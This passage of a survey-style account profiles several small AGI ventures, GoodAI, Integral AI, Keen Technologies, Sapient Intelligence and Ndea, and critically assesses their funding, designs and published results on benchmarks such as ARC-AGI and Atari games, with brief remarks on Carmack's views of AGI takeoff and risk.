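Marek Rosa funded his venture himself with money he made from the game *Space Engineers*. He runs Keen Software House, a games studio in Prague, and started an AI team there in January 2014. In *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, Rosa (2015) announced that the team had 15 members and expected human-level AI to take ten years or more. He planned to earn money later by licensing artificial brains to companies that made robots and software.

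The team became GoodAI in July 2015. In *GoodAI One Year Later* (2016), Rosa says he had kept adding money and wanted a reserve of at least $10 million. He counted 30 researchers, although GoodAI's history gives 20 for the same month. The company also opened a consulting business, but its research depended mainly on its founder. Rosa therefore had more freedom than Lenat or Goertzel, who had to satisfy outside funders.

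GoodAI's first product was Brain Simulator, a program in which researchers could connect modules for vision, memory and movement. The team used it to build an AI that learned to play Pong, which DeepMind's program had already learned along with six other games. Rosa told The Next Web that his team still had several narrow systems and hoped to replace them with more universal ones as it learned more.

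By 2016 GoodAI had a clearer theory. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes intelligence as a search for solutions, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. In the paper's example, a newborn who has to get to an airport has almost no chance of finding the right sequence of movements by trial and error. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can combine those skills later, even though her parents did not teach them with an airport in mind.

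If a task takes ten steps, with ten possible actions at each step, a learner who gets no feedback until the end may have to try up to 10^10, or ten billion, sequences. If a teacher divides the task into two five-step skills and rewards the learner for each one, there are at most 2 × 10^5, or 200,000, sequences to try, which is 50,000 times fewer.

Rosa and Feyereisl also saw a benefit for safety. A system that had been taught many skills would probably use them to reach a new goal, just as the child would walk to the airport rather than try to fly. It would therefore be less likely to invent a harmful method its teachers had never considered.

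GoodAI began to design a "School for AI", with a curriculum of tasks in a suitable order. The approach depends on a learner that keeps its old skills while adding new ones and recognises when an old skill applies. A good curriculum cannot by itself prevent catastrophic forgetting, so GoodAI worked on networks that would grow as they learned. In 2017 it also asked the public for help.

### The General AI Challenge

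GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge in February 2017 and pledged $5 million in prizes over the following years. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the first subject, gradual learning, which means reusing existing knowledge. Each agent exchanged characters with a program that set it simple tasks and told it when it was doing well. To win, an agent had to complete a secret series of tasks in the fewest steps, which would require reusing what it had learned from earlier ones.

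Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered. Only 13 entries arrived, and eight of them included a working agent. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the best agent completed nearly a quarter of the tasks, and the company awarded none of the $30,000 it had set aside for agents. The jury also chose no winner for the best idea, but divided a second prize of $7,000 among four finalists, including a former astronaut and a software engineer who had spent about 150 hours of his spare time on his entry.

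The low score is weaker evidence about gradual learning than it seems. Some agents used all 24 hours of their computing time on the first task, and GoodAI admitted that the way agents had to exchange characters had caused unnecessary technical trouble. GoodAI had also made the secret tasks much harder than the practice ones by adding a "scrambler" meant to encourage general solutions. Most of the finalists were working alone or in their spare time, so the round is better evidence that a small prize failed to attract a serious research effort.

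GoodAI planned to repeat the round in 2018, but its company history doesn't list a second attempt. It does list a different round that year, on how to stop developers from neglecting safety in a race to build AGI. GoodAI's *Round results* lists prizes of $3,000 for the best proposals, including one on international coordination, and $2,000 for the runners-up. The cash awards from the two rounds came to no more than about $25,000, or 0.5% of the $5 million.

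### Badger, games and drones

The company's next design was Badger. *BADGER* (2019) describes an agent made up of many small "experts" that communicate with each other. The experts share basic rules of behaviour but have different memories, so they can take on different roles. GoodAI hoped their communication would itself become a method of learning, which the agent could apply to new tasks.

The paper's list of next steps includes evidence still needed to show that Badger could learn gradually, work on harder problems and improve itself, and that the design could lead to human-level AGI at all. GoodAI continued to develop the idea, and in 2020 offered $300,000 in grants for related research elsewhere.

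According to its history, GoodAI began focusing on large language models in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. The company began developing *AI People*, a game whose characters use these models to decide what to do and say. The characters need to remember earlier conversations, so GoodAI worked on long-term memory, which stores information outside the model and retrieves it when needed.

*Beyond Prompts* (2024) describes the company's test for this kind of memory. An agent has one very long conversation, with filler text between the parts that matter, and must recall and combine things it read much earlier. GoodAI reported that agents combining OpenAI's GPT-4 with GoodAI's memory system did better than GPT-4 alone. It released the test and the agents so others could check the result. This work still served the old aim of gradual learning, but the agents' general abilities came from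 a frontier laboratory's model.

GoodAI also turned to robotics. *Prometheus* (Rosa, 2025) describes how four engineers built two working prototypes of an indoor drone in four months. The drone sent a language model a text description of what its camera saw, together with a goal such as searching a floor for people. The model returned commands to take off, turn or move to a certain point, and separate software on the drone carried them out. The model ran in the cloud, but the company wanted to move it onto the drone so that the drone could work without a signal.

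Rosa decided to turn the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype in June and was looking for fire brigades and industrial companies to test it. The business also hopes to work in defence logistics.

Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site, still carries GoodAI's promise not to be distracted by narrow AI. But *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life* (2024), an interview with Rosa, introduces GoodAI as "initially" a research organisation for general AI. The company still names general AI as its long-term goal, and Rosa cannot have missed his original estimate of ten years or more, because it has no end date. So far GoodAI has produced a memory test, a game and a drone. Unlike Cycorp and Novamente, it cannot attribute these limited results to client work. The more likely reason is that its own designs never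 learned as broadly as the language models it eventually adopted.

### Integral AI's claim of success

Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, who had both worked at Google, founded Integral AI in 2021. In December 2025 Integral AI announced from Tokyo that it had successfully tested the world's first "AGI-capable" model. Unlike the many projects that have advertised AGI work with little sign of activity, it said it had a working system, and it gave a definition of AGI with three requirements:

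- The system teaches itself new skills in unfamiliar fields, without existing data or human help.
- It learns them without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
- It uses no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

The definition leaves out most of what people usually mean by general intelligence. It sets no minimum number or difficulty for the skills the system has to learn, so a robot that taught itself a few simple household jobs might qualify. But it is very strict about unintended side effects, which would include breaking things, as people often do while they learn.

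The energy limit is also demanding, but at least it is easy to measure. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, so ten hours of practice uses about one kilowatt-hour. A robot whose computer and motors used 500 watts would have to learn the same skill in two hours.

The announcement contains no such measurements. It says the model's structure mirrors the layers of the neocortex, and that robots learned new skills in real-world settings without supervision. It does not name the skills, mention an outside tester, or say how many attempts the robots needed, how often they succeeded or how much energy they used. Tarifi himself called the model "still in its infancy", and "AGI-capable" seems to mean that the company expects it to become AGI with further development.

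In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) called the announcement a credible claim that AGI, or at least its foundation, might have arrived. He wrote this after interviewing Tarifi for his podcast, but an interview cannot test a design. Vicarious also announced its CAPTCHA result without a paper, and four years later it published a method that largely justified the claim. Integral AI could justify its claim sooner by letting an outside laboratory choose unfamiliar tasks and measure how much electricity the robot uses to learn them.

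## Keen Technologies: learning from experience with six researchers

Keen Technologies is a company in Dallas, Texas, that hopes to reach AGI with programs that learn from their own experience. John Carmack, the programmer of *Doom* and *Quake*, founded it in 2022. Like Marek Rosa of GoodAI, he came to AGI from video games. Richard Sutton, the principal founder of reinforcement learning, joined in 2023 and left in 2026. The company's best documented result is a robot that learns to play Atari games with a camera and a real joystick.

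### Why Carmack took investors' money

Carmack became interested in AGI while working on virtual reality at Facebook's Oculus. OpenAI's leaders tried to hire him, although he knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, for a reading list and worked through about 40 papers. In a 2019 announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Carmack wondered how he would fare with "a problem where the solution really isn't in sight".

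In August 2022 Carmack raised $20 million from investors including the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the Shopify founder Tobias Lütke and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded SSI. According to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*, he could have paid the whole sum himself but thought other people's money would make him more disciplined. He had once run a rocket company, Armadillo Aerospace, alongside his software work, and after it closed he decided he had not been "all-in" enough. He left Facebook's parent company, Meta, in December 2022.

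He promised the investors very little. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, from early 2023, he said the bet "might pan out, it probably won't". He put his own chance of success at a couple of percent and the value of AGI in the trillions of dollars. Two percent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, a thousand times what he had raised, but the 2% is a guess. He was much more modest than Goertzel or Voss, who both said they mainly needed more staff.

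Carmack wanted to be independent because he thought the large laboratories suffered from groupthink. They hired from the same pool of researchers and could copy each other's results within months, so he saw value in someone trying a different direction. He also wanted to avoid the commercial work that had diverted Novamente and Vicarious, and said he had no near-term business plans. He meant to make the $20 million last about ten years and to put off large-scale training until he understood the half-dozen ideas he thought were missing.

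Carmack believed a small team could find them because the program for AGI would be short, perhaps a few tens of thousands of lines. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimated the brain's share at about 40 megabytes. This is a reasonable argument that the program could be short, but a short program could still be hard to find or need a lot of compute to learn. Carmack himself expected a simple program running on a massive scale.

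### Sutton and the rest of the team

Sutton joined in September 2023. He co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Carmack had read twice, and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods backed by more compute beat methods that rely on hand-built knowledge. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), gives the partners' aim as a genuine AI prototype by 2030, including AGI "signs of life". Sutton kept his posts at the institute and the University of Alberta.

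*Research Directions*, Carmack's slides for a 2025 talk, lists six researchers at Keen Technologies: Carmack, Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. Keen's $20 million is about $3.3 million per researcher, compared with about $140 million per employee at SSI. Sutton and Javed left in July 2026, so four of the six remain, barring any later changes.

### One stream of experience

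Large language models train on text in random order, and each update to their weights draws on a huge number of unrelated passages. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack compares this to throwing everything in a blender. He thinks the mixing is necessary because a model trained on a library one book at a time would forget each book while learning the next.

People and animals have to learn from experiences that arrive once and in order, and what they do now affects what they see next. Keen wants an agent that can learn under the same conditions, from a single environment, and that never stops learning. Many researchers run dozens of copies of a game at once, which gives the program more varied examples. Carmack accepts that this is faster, but he thinks a method that fails with one copy must lack something that animals have.

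Sutton and Javed defend the approach with what they call the big world hypothesis. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes this as the claim that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. If the hypothesis is right, any agent will keep meeting situations its training did not cover and will have to learn from them on the spot.

Carmack was less sure that this ruled out language models. He called their achievements "awe inspiring" and admitted he was a little wary that they might make traditional reinforcement learning unnecessary. He suggested testing one by asking it to learn, carefully, how to do well in an environment absent from its training data. He thought success would be an important lesson even if it were grotesquely inefficient.

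GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a nearly perfect score in one set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. This is a good reason to take Carmack's worry seriously. But the benchmark counts moves and does not test reaction speed, and a model that works out a game in one session does not necessarily remember it in the next. Keen's approach could still have an advantage in tasks that require fast reactions or months of accumulated practice.

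### Carmack's missteps

Carmack writes in his notes that he spent the first years writing low-level code for graphics chips, as he had done for games, and only gradually moved to PyTorch, the standard tool for trying out research ideas quickly. He also admits that he spent too long on small experiments on his own machines before renting larger ones.

He originally planned to have an agent watch television before it played games. If it already understood that objects still exist when out of sight, he reasoned, it would learn games more easily. He imagined an endless wall of videos and games that the agent could explore out of curiosity. He dropped the idea because playing several games was hard enough by itself.

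He first chose the Sega Master System for the games, partly to be contrary. It is slightly more advanced than the Atari 2600. He switched to Atari so that he could compare his results with the many that other researchers had published. Atari games also have the advantage that nobody designed them to suit a particular theory of AI.

DeepMind taught programs to play Atari games from the screen in 2013, and later programs have matched or beaten the best reported human scores on most of them. Carmack objects to how much practice the programs need, usually 200 million frames, which is 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. He compares their results with those of a graduate student who has played for about an hour.

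### Problems that Atari games still pose

In most research software, a video game pauses until the program chooses an action, which then takes effect immediately. In the real world, things keep moving while the program calculates, and its actions take effect late. Carmack found that older learning methods cope fairly well with a delay, though scores on Breakout fall quickly. Many newer methods fail because they predict what each action will do on the assumption that the result appears at once. A programmer can fix this by specifying the exact delay, but Carmack regards that as avoiding the problem.

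Catastrophic forgetting is harder to fix. An agent that masters one game and then spends millions of steps on others plays almost at random when it returns to the first. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, so some trace of the skill remains. The agent forgets because every change to its network's weights slightly changes the network's output in every situation, including those in games it is not currently playing. Even small random changes can destroy a skill over billions of updates.

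Experience replay helps. DeepMind also used it, and Carmack would be willing to keep terabytes of old experiences for it. But a program that trains on recordings cannot test its new estimates, and he warns that it can drift into "a coherent fantasy untested by reality". If it overrates an untried move, for example, nothing in the recordings will correct the error.

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning new things the longer it trains. The program BBF, one of the fastest learners on Atari, improves dramatically when its designers reset parts of its network during training. Carmack takes this as a sign that something is fundamentally wrong with current methods.

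He also wants transfer, in which experience with earlier games makes a new one easier. A person who has played dozens of arcade games knows to dodge moving objects and to try the button. He complains that even the best programs begin each new game like an idiot. Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many games, had more difficulty learning a new one than an untrained network did. In OpenAI's *Sonic the Hedgehog* contest, the winning programs learned the test levels from scratch.

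The last difficulty is sparse rewards. Many Atari games give points every few seconds, so the program quickly learns whether it is doing well, while most useful jobs give a clear result only after a long series of actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring, and programs still need orders of magnitude more practice than people. Carmack suggests making every game this hard by withholding the score until the player loses a life or the game ends. The program would then need some other reason to explore, such as a reward for curiosity.

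He proposed a benchmark that would test several of these abilities together. An agent would play perhaps eight games in turn and go through the whole set three times. It would play each game for 400,000 frames, or just under two hours, in each round, for a total of 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours. Only the scores from the last round would count, so an agent that learned quickly but forgot everything would do badly. To pass, an agent would at least have to beat the scores BBF gets when it learns each game from scratch. This is a sensible minimum, because an agent that couldn't do so would have gained nothing from its earlier experience.

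### Physical Atari

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Keen built to study learning in real time. A small computer with a five-inch screen runs the game at 60 frames a second. A webcam films the screen, and a desktop computer chooses one of 18 actions. A robot called the Robotroller then uses three motors to move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button. Reading the score from the camera image had been the trickiest part of an earlier version, so the screen now shows changes in the score as coded markers next to the game.

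The researchers put the cost at under $1,000, presumably excluding the desktop computer. Other laboratories can print the plastic parts on a consumer 3D printer. The team needed several attempts to make the robot durable. Plastic gears in the motors wore out, and then the joystick did, because the robot jerked it too hard. The team switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's force when it draws too much current.

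The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a change on the screen, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action. That delay is similar to a person's reaction time, and it alone lets the game advance about ten frames (0.165 × 60 = 9.9) before a response can take effect. The network therefore receives a summary of its recent actions along with the picture, since some of those actions have yet to affect the screen.

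The learning method is a descendant of DeepMind's. The network estimates Q-values, but each target uses the rewards from the next 12 frames instead of only one:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹¹r₁₂ + γ¹² × max Q(s₁₂, a)

The agent sees 30 frames a second, so 12 frames cover 0.4 seconds. A single update can therefore use a reward to adjust the value of an action taken before the delay. The discount γ is 0.99 per frame, so a point ten seconds away counts for about 5% of an immediate one (0.99^300 = 0.049). This makes the method in this form unsuited to games with sparse rewards.

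In the main experiment, the agent learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, starting each run from scratch. The researchers did four or five runs per game with the same settings, and each run lasted five and a half hours. The agent improved on all six games, with similar results across runs. The experiments took about 145 hours in total and needed no human intervention.

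It is hard to tell how well the agent played by human standards because its results can't be compared with a person's score. Javed and colleagues averaged its reward per step from the beginning of the run, which includes its clumsy early play. The markers also record only whether the score went up or down, so a 10-point dot in Ms. Pac-Man counts as much as a bonus worth thousands. These measurements are still a reasonable way to check whether an agent is learning.

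A second experiment tested whether the skills would carry over to another robot. After six hours of learning, the researchers moved each agent to a different Robotroller and joystick, built to the same design, and stopped it from learning further. The agents did worse on all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. A DeepMind program had also done worse on Vicarious's altered versions of Breakout.

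The researchers then let agents continue learning on the new robot in two of the games, and their play improved. This is the paper's best evidence for Keen's approach, because continued learning helped even though the team had made the two robots as alike as it could. But the experiment did not include an agent that had practised on several robots from the start, which might have coped with a new one without further learning.

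Physical Atari shows that an existing method can learn in real time on a cheap robot, and that small physical differences matter. It deals mainly with delay, one of the problems Carmack described. Each agent took hours to learn a single game from scratch, which is still very far from general AI. The experiments did not test whether an agent could remember an old game or use it to learn a new one.

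Javed and Modayil also worked on a walking robot with the Openmind Research Institute in Canada. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this four-legged machine, built from about $2,200 of parts, learned to walk from its own movements in roughly an hour. It succeeded with two quite different learning methods, which suggests that learning directly on a robot does not depend on finding one particular algorithm. However, walking back and forth is another single skill, and the robot received a reward for every bit of progress.

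### Sutton and Javed leave

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they had left Keen to start their own company, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton praised Carmack and described the new venture as a "slightly different path". Sutton also called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed fundamentally new ideas.

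Carmack's notes from the previous year suggest one source of the difference. Sutton and Modayil wanted agents that learn from each moment as it happens, without storing past experiences. Carmack doubted that such agents could learn varied tasks over several days. Physical Atari followed his view. Each batch of 16 training examples contained the four most recent and 12 chosen at random from stored experience. Nichols says Oak Lab's methods neither store nor replay data.

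Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton's 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture* outlines a possible design, in which every weight has its own learning rate, which the system learns to set. In principle, such a system could protect the weights an old skill depends on while changing others quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with both founders, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He may be right, but Carmack still considered it an open problem after working with him for more than a year.

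Sutton also estimates in the interview that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that in June he argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result three months later is strong evidence against this. He could reply that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof, while an agent in the physical world has to judge its results from experience.

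### Carmack's forecasts and views on risk

Around 2019 Carmack gave even odds that AGI would show clear signs of life by 2030. By early 2023 he had raised this to 60%, and he put the chance by 2050 at 95%. By signs of life he meant a being on a computer that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, even if it had little economic value. He compared it to a toddler that cannot multiply but can learn from a teacher. Like Goertzel's later forecasts, these are about the whole field and can come true even if Keen fails. They will be hard to score, since people who agree that a system is intelligent may still disagree about whether it is conscious.

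Carmack expects AGI to be very good for the world. The most ordinary use he imagines is artificial remote workers that companies could hire by the day, the way they now rent computers. He told Dallas Innovates that welcoming "artificial beings" would greatly speed up human progress, just as a world of eight billion people is better off than one of 50 million.

He has also said that he does not expect the kind of fast takeoff that Yudkowsky feared. One reason he gives is that an AGI would need specialised hardware, so it could not copy itself onto ordinary computers across the internet. He doesn't dismiss AI safety research, but he would not put his own money into it yet. He thinks researchers will know what to do only when they have a clearer idea of what AGI looks like, and he expects them to have enough time.

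An AGI that could write software might design a different system that runs on ordinary machines, which weakens the hardware argument. His confidence about timing is also hard to square with his view that only half a dozen ideas are missing, since the last of them could produce a sudden jump in ability and leave little time for safety work. Keen's approach would add another difficulty, because an agent that never stops learning could come to behave differently from the version its builders tested.

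## Sapient Intelligence and Ndea: small models and the ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test how well a system learns a new rule from very few examples. Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, became known in 2025 for a tiny neural network that did surprisingly well on the puzzles. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, founded both Ndea and the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. Sapient and Ndea are both small companies that hope to reach AGI with a new design that needs far less data than large language models do.

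### What the puzzles look like

Chollet published the first version in 2019, together with a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two or three. The test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Here is a smaller puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

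```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
2 . .   . . .     . . .   . . .     5 . .   ? ? ?
. . . → . . .     . 3 . → . . .     . . 1 → ? ? ?
. . .   2 . .     . . 4   . 3 4     6 . .   ? ? ?
```

The first example could mean "move everything down two rows" or "turn the grid upside down". The second rules out both, because the 3 moves down only one row and the 4 stays where it is. A better rule is that everything falls until something stops it. In the test, the 1 therefore falls to the bottom row and the 5 lands on top of the 6:

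```
. . .
5 . .
6 . 1
```

Neither example shows one cell landing on another. People fill this gap with the everyday idea that solid things don't pass through each other. The designers call such ideas core knowledge, and they try to make puzzles that need nothing else, so that knowing many facts or words gives no advantage.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the series developed. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles usually require several rules or steps. They take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among the design goals. The best entry in that year's competition,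 from a team at Nvidia, solved 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover even the goal. The score for each level depends on the number of moves. If a strong but typical human tester needs *h* moves and the AI needs *a*, then:

level score = (h/a)²

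An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, which a player can sometimes win by luck.

### Sapient Intelligence

Guan Wang and William Chen met as high-school students in Michigan and later studied together at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their first well-known project was OpenChat, a small language model trained on a carefully chosen set of conversations. Chen says Elon Musk's company xAI then offered them a multimillion-dollar pay package (Roytburg, 2025, *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*). They declined because they thought large language models had structural limits, and later founded Sapient.

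When Sapient Intelligence announced its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in July 2025, it quoted Wang's belief that the model would "reach, then surpass, human intelligence". Chen expects AGI within the next decade and hopes Sapient will build it first.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network with two connected modules. Both are recurrent, which means that they run repeatedly and use the results of their previous run each time. A fast module does detailed calculations, while a slow module is supposed to plan. Each keeps its work so far in a state, a large set of numbers. With *x* for the puzzle, the two updates are:

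fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, x)

slow state ← g(slow state, fast state)

In the experiments, each pass had two cycles. In each cycle, the fast module ran twice and then the slow module ran once, for six runs per pass. The network then converted the slow module's state into an answer and estimated whether to stop or continue. If it continued, the next pass started from the modules' latest states, so the network could improve its answer over up to 16 passes.

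Each module has four layers, so over 16 passes a puzzle goes through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers of calculation. HRM needs only 27 million parameters because it reuses the same few layers. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese language model, has 671 billion, about 25,000 times as many. The difference in running cost is smaller. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing layers reduces the number of parameters but not the number of calculation steps.

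Wang and colleagues based the two speeds on the brain, where some areas respond quickly and others combine information over longer periods. They found that after training, activity in the slow module was about three times as varied as in the fast one, and they found a similar pattern in data from the mouse cortex. They acknowledge that this correlation does not show that the hierarchy makes the model work.

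### Scores and training data

HRM solved 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, with two attempts at each. The scores below come from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which also introduces the even smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with HRM's training data | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
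| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | Not public | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Sapient emphasised that HRM had learned from only about 1,000 examples. That was the number of original puzzles, but Wang and colleagues also rotated, flipped and recoloured them to make up to 1,000 versions of each, close to a million in all. At test time, HRM answered 1,000 versions of each puzzle and chose its two most common answers.

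Wang and colleagues also claim near-perfect accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles after 1,000 examples, but the near-perfect results come from experiments with about 3.8 million training puzzles. With 1,000, HRM solved 55%, which is still impressive, since the large language models they tried solved none.

HRM also had an advantage over the language models on ARC-AGI. A language model reads a puzzle's examples and has to work out the rule on the spot. HRM learns the rule beforehand by training on the puzzle's own examples. When tested, it gets only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, so its weights must already contain the rule. The correct test answers stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, but a trained HRM cannot attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data.

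### Which parts of HRM mattered

The ARC Prize team tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on the newer ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was nine points below the 41% the team reports for the public puzzles, a drop on the high side of normal. The team would have expected about 10% or less if HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles, so the ARC-AGI-1 result was real, but they did not regard 2% on ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful progress.

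The ARC Prize team then changed one part of HRM at a time. Sapient's comparison with an ordinary network had changed both the modules and the repeated passes, so it could not show which change had raised the score. The ARC Prize team replaced the two modules with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and kept everything else the same. The transformer had the same number of parameters and, without any tuning, came within about five points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may account for part of the gap.

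Refinement had a much larger effect. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both made only one pass in the test.

Another experiment trained HRM only on examples from the 400 puzzles it would face in the test. It still scored 31%, down from 41%, so most of its success came from practice on those examples and relatively little from skills learned on other puzzles. The altered versions of each puzzle also helped, although 300 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000.

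Konstantin Schürholt, who led this analysis, works for Ndea, which shares Sapient's long-term goal but has a different theory of how to reach it. His affiliation is a reason for some caution, but the ARC Prize team published its code, and an unconnected researcher soon reached a similar conclusion.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, argued that HRM's two states didn't need a biological explanation because one is the current answer and the other is the reasoning that led to it. TRM keeps both states but updates them with a single small network of two layers. It updates the reasoning six times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the process.

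TRM did better than HRM on both versions of ARC-AGI with about a quarter of the parameters, which suggests that HRM's hierarchy wasn't essential. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudoku puzzles. Splitting its network into separate fast and slow networks reduced this to 82.4%. Adding layers also lowered the score, probably because a larger network memorised the few training examples.

TRM modifies the ARC Prize team's conclusion in one respect. HRM saves memory by calculating its weight changes from only the last step of each module. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used the same shortcut in TRM, its Sudoku accuracy fell to 56.5%. Repetition within each pass can therefore matter a great deal if training accounts for the whole sequence. This supports repeated calculation in general, but not a division between a planner and a worker. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise concludes from later analyses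 that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence.

### Sapient's response and later plans

Wang and colleagues discussed the findings with the ARC Prize team and said that letting HRM read a puzzle's examples, instead of a label, was a complex engineering problem. They said that in earlier versions, reading the examples had worked well on larger sets of similar puzzles, but labels had worked much better on the small ARC-AGI set. The ARC Prize team did not repeat those experiments.

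Three months after the analysis, Chen still told Roytburg that "a change in the architecture" had given HRM its depth of reasoning. That claim is defensible if the architecture includes the repeated passes. But Sapient Intelligence's home page, *Brain-inspired Artificial General Intelligence*, puts the slow controller and fast worker, which made little difference, at the centre of the company's plan for AGI.

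Chen also said that Sapient's models matched the best existing methods in tasks such as weather prediction and made up facts far less often than language models, but Roytburg gives no figures for either claim. In late 2025 the company was preparing a second version of HRM, a US office and a new funding round. Like Keen, it regarded continuous learning as the next major problem.

### Ndea and program synthesis

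Chollet created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and left Google after about ten years. Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier. They started Ndea in 2024. *Ndea*, a listing by the start-up investor Y Combinator, places the company in the investor's Winter 2026 group with a team of 15. Ndea does not appear to have published its total funding. The company aims to build AGI that can make scientific discoveries, and then to use it as a "factory for rapid scientific advancement".

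Its main method is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into the right output. For the puzzle with falling cells, the program might be "in each column, move every coloured cell down until it is blocked". Once a program fits all the examples, the computer runs it on the test grid. People can read the program and check whether it reproduces the examples exactly.

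The problem is the number of possible programs. With 50 basic operations and programs of six steps, there are 50^6, or about 16 billion. Ndea wants neural networks to guide the search. If a network could narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 5^6, or 15,625, programs would be left, a million times fewer. But if the network leaves out an operation that the solution needs, the search fails.

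Chollet and Knoop had made the case for this combination shortly before they announced the company, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), which said that deep learning was not enough to beat their prize competition. Within months, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, made what *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1. Knoop and Chollet were discussing a competition with strict limits on computing, so o3's result didn't prove them wrong, but it showed that language models could go further on the puzzles than many people had expected.

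Some of the best recent evidence for Ndea's approach comes from outside the company. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a two-person project that searches for programs without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with about 30 seconds of processor time and a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The two methods evidently solved partly different puzzles, but running them side by side is simpler than having one guide the other.

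Ndea has shown much less. By late 2026, its public output seems to have consisted mainly of interviews with researchers in the field and Schürholt's work on HRM, with no system or benchmark score of its own for outsiders to test. This lack of results is weak evidence against the approach, because the company is young and may prefer to work privately.

### Large models catch up

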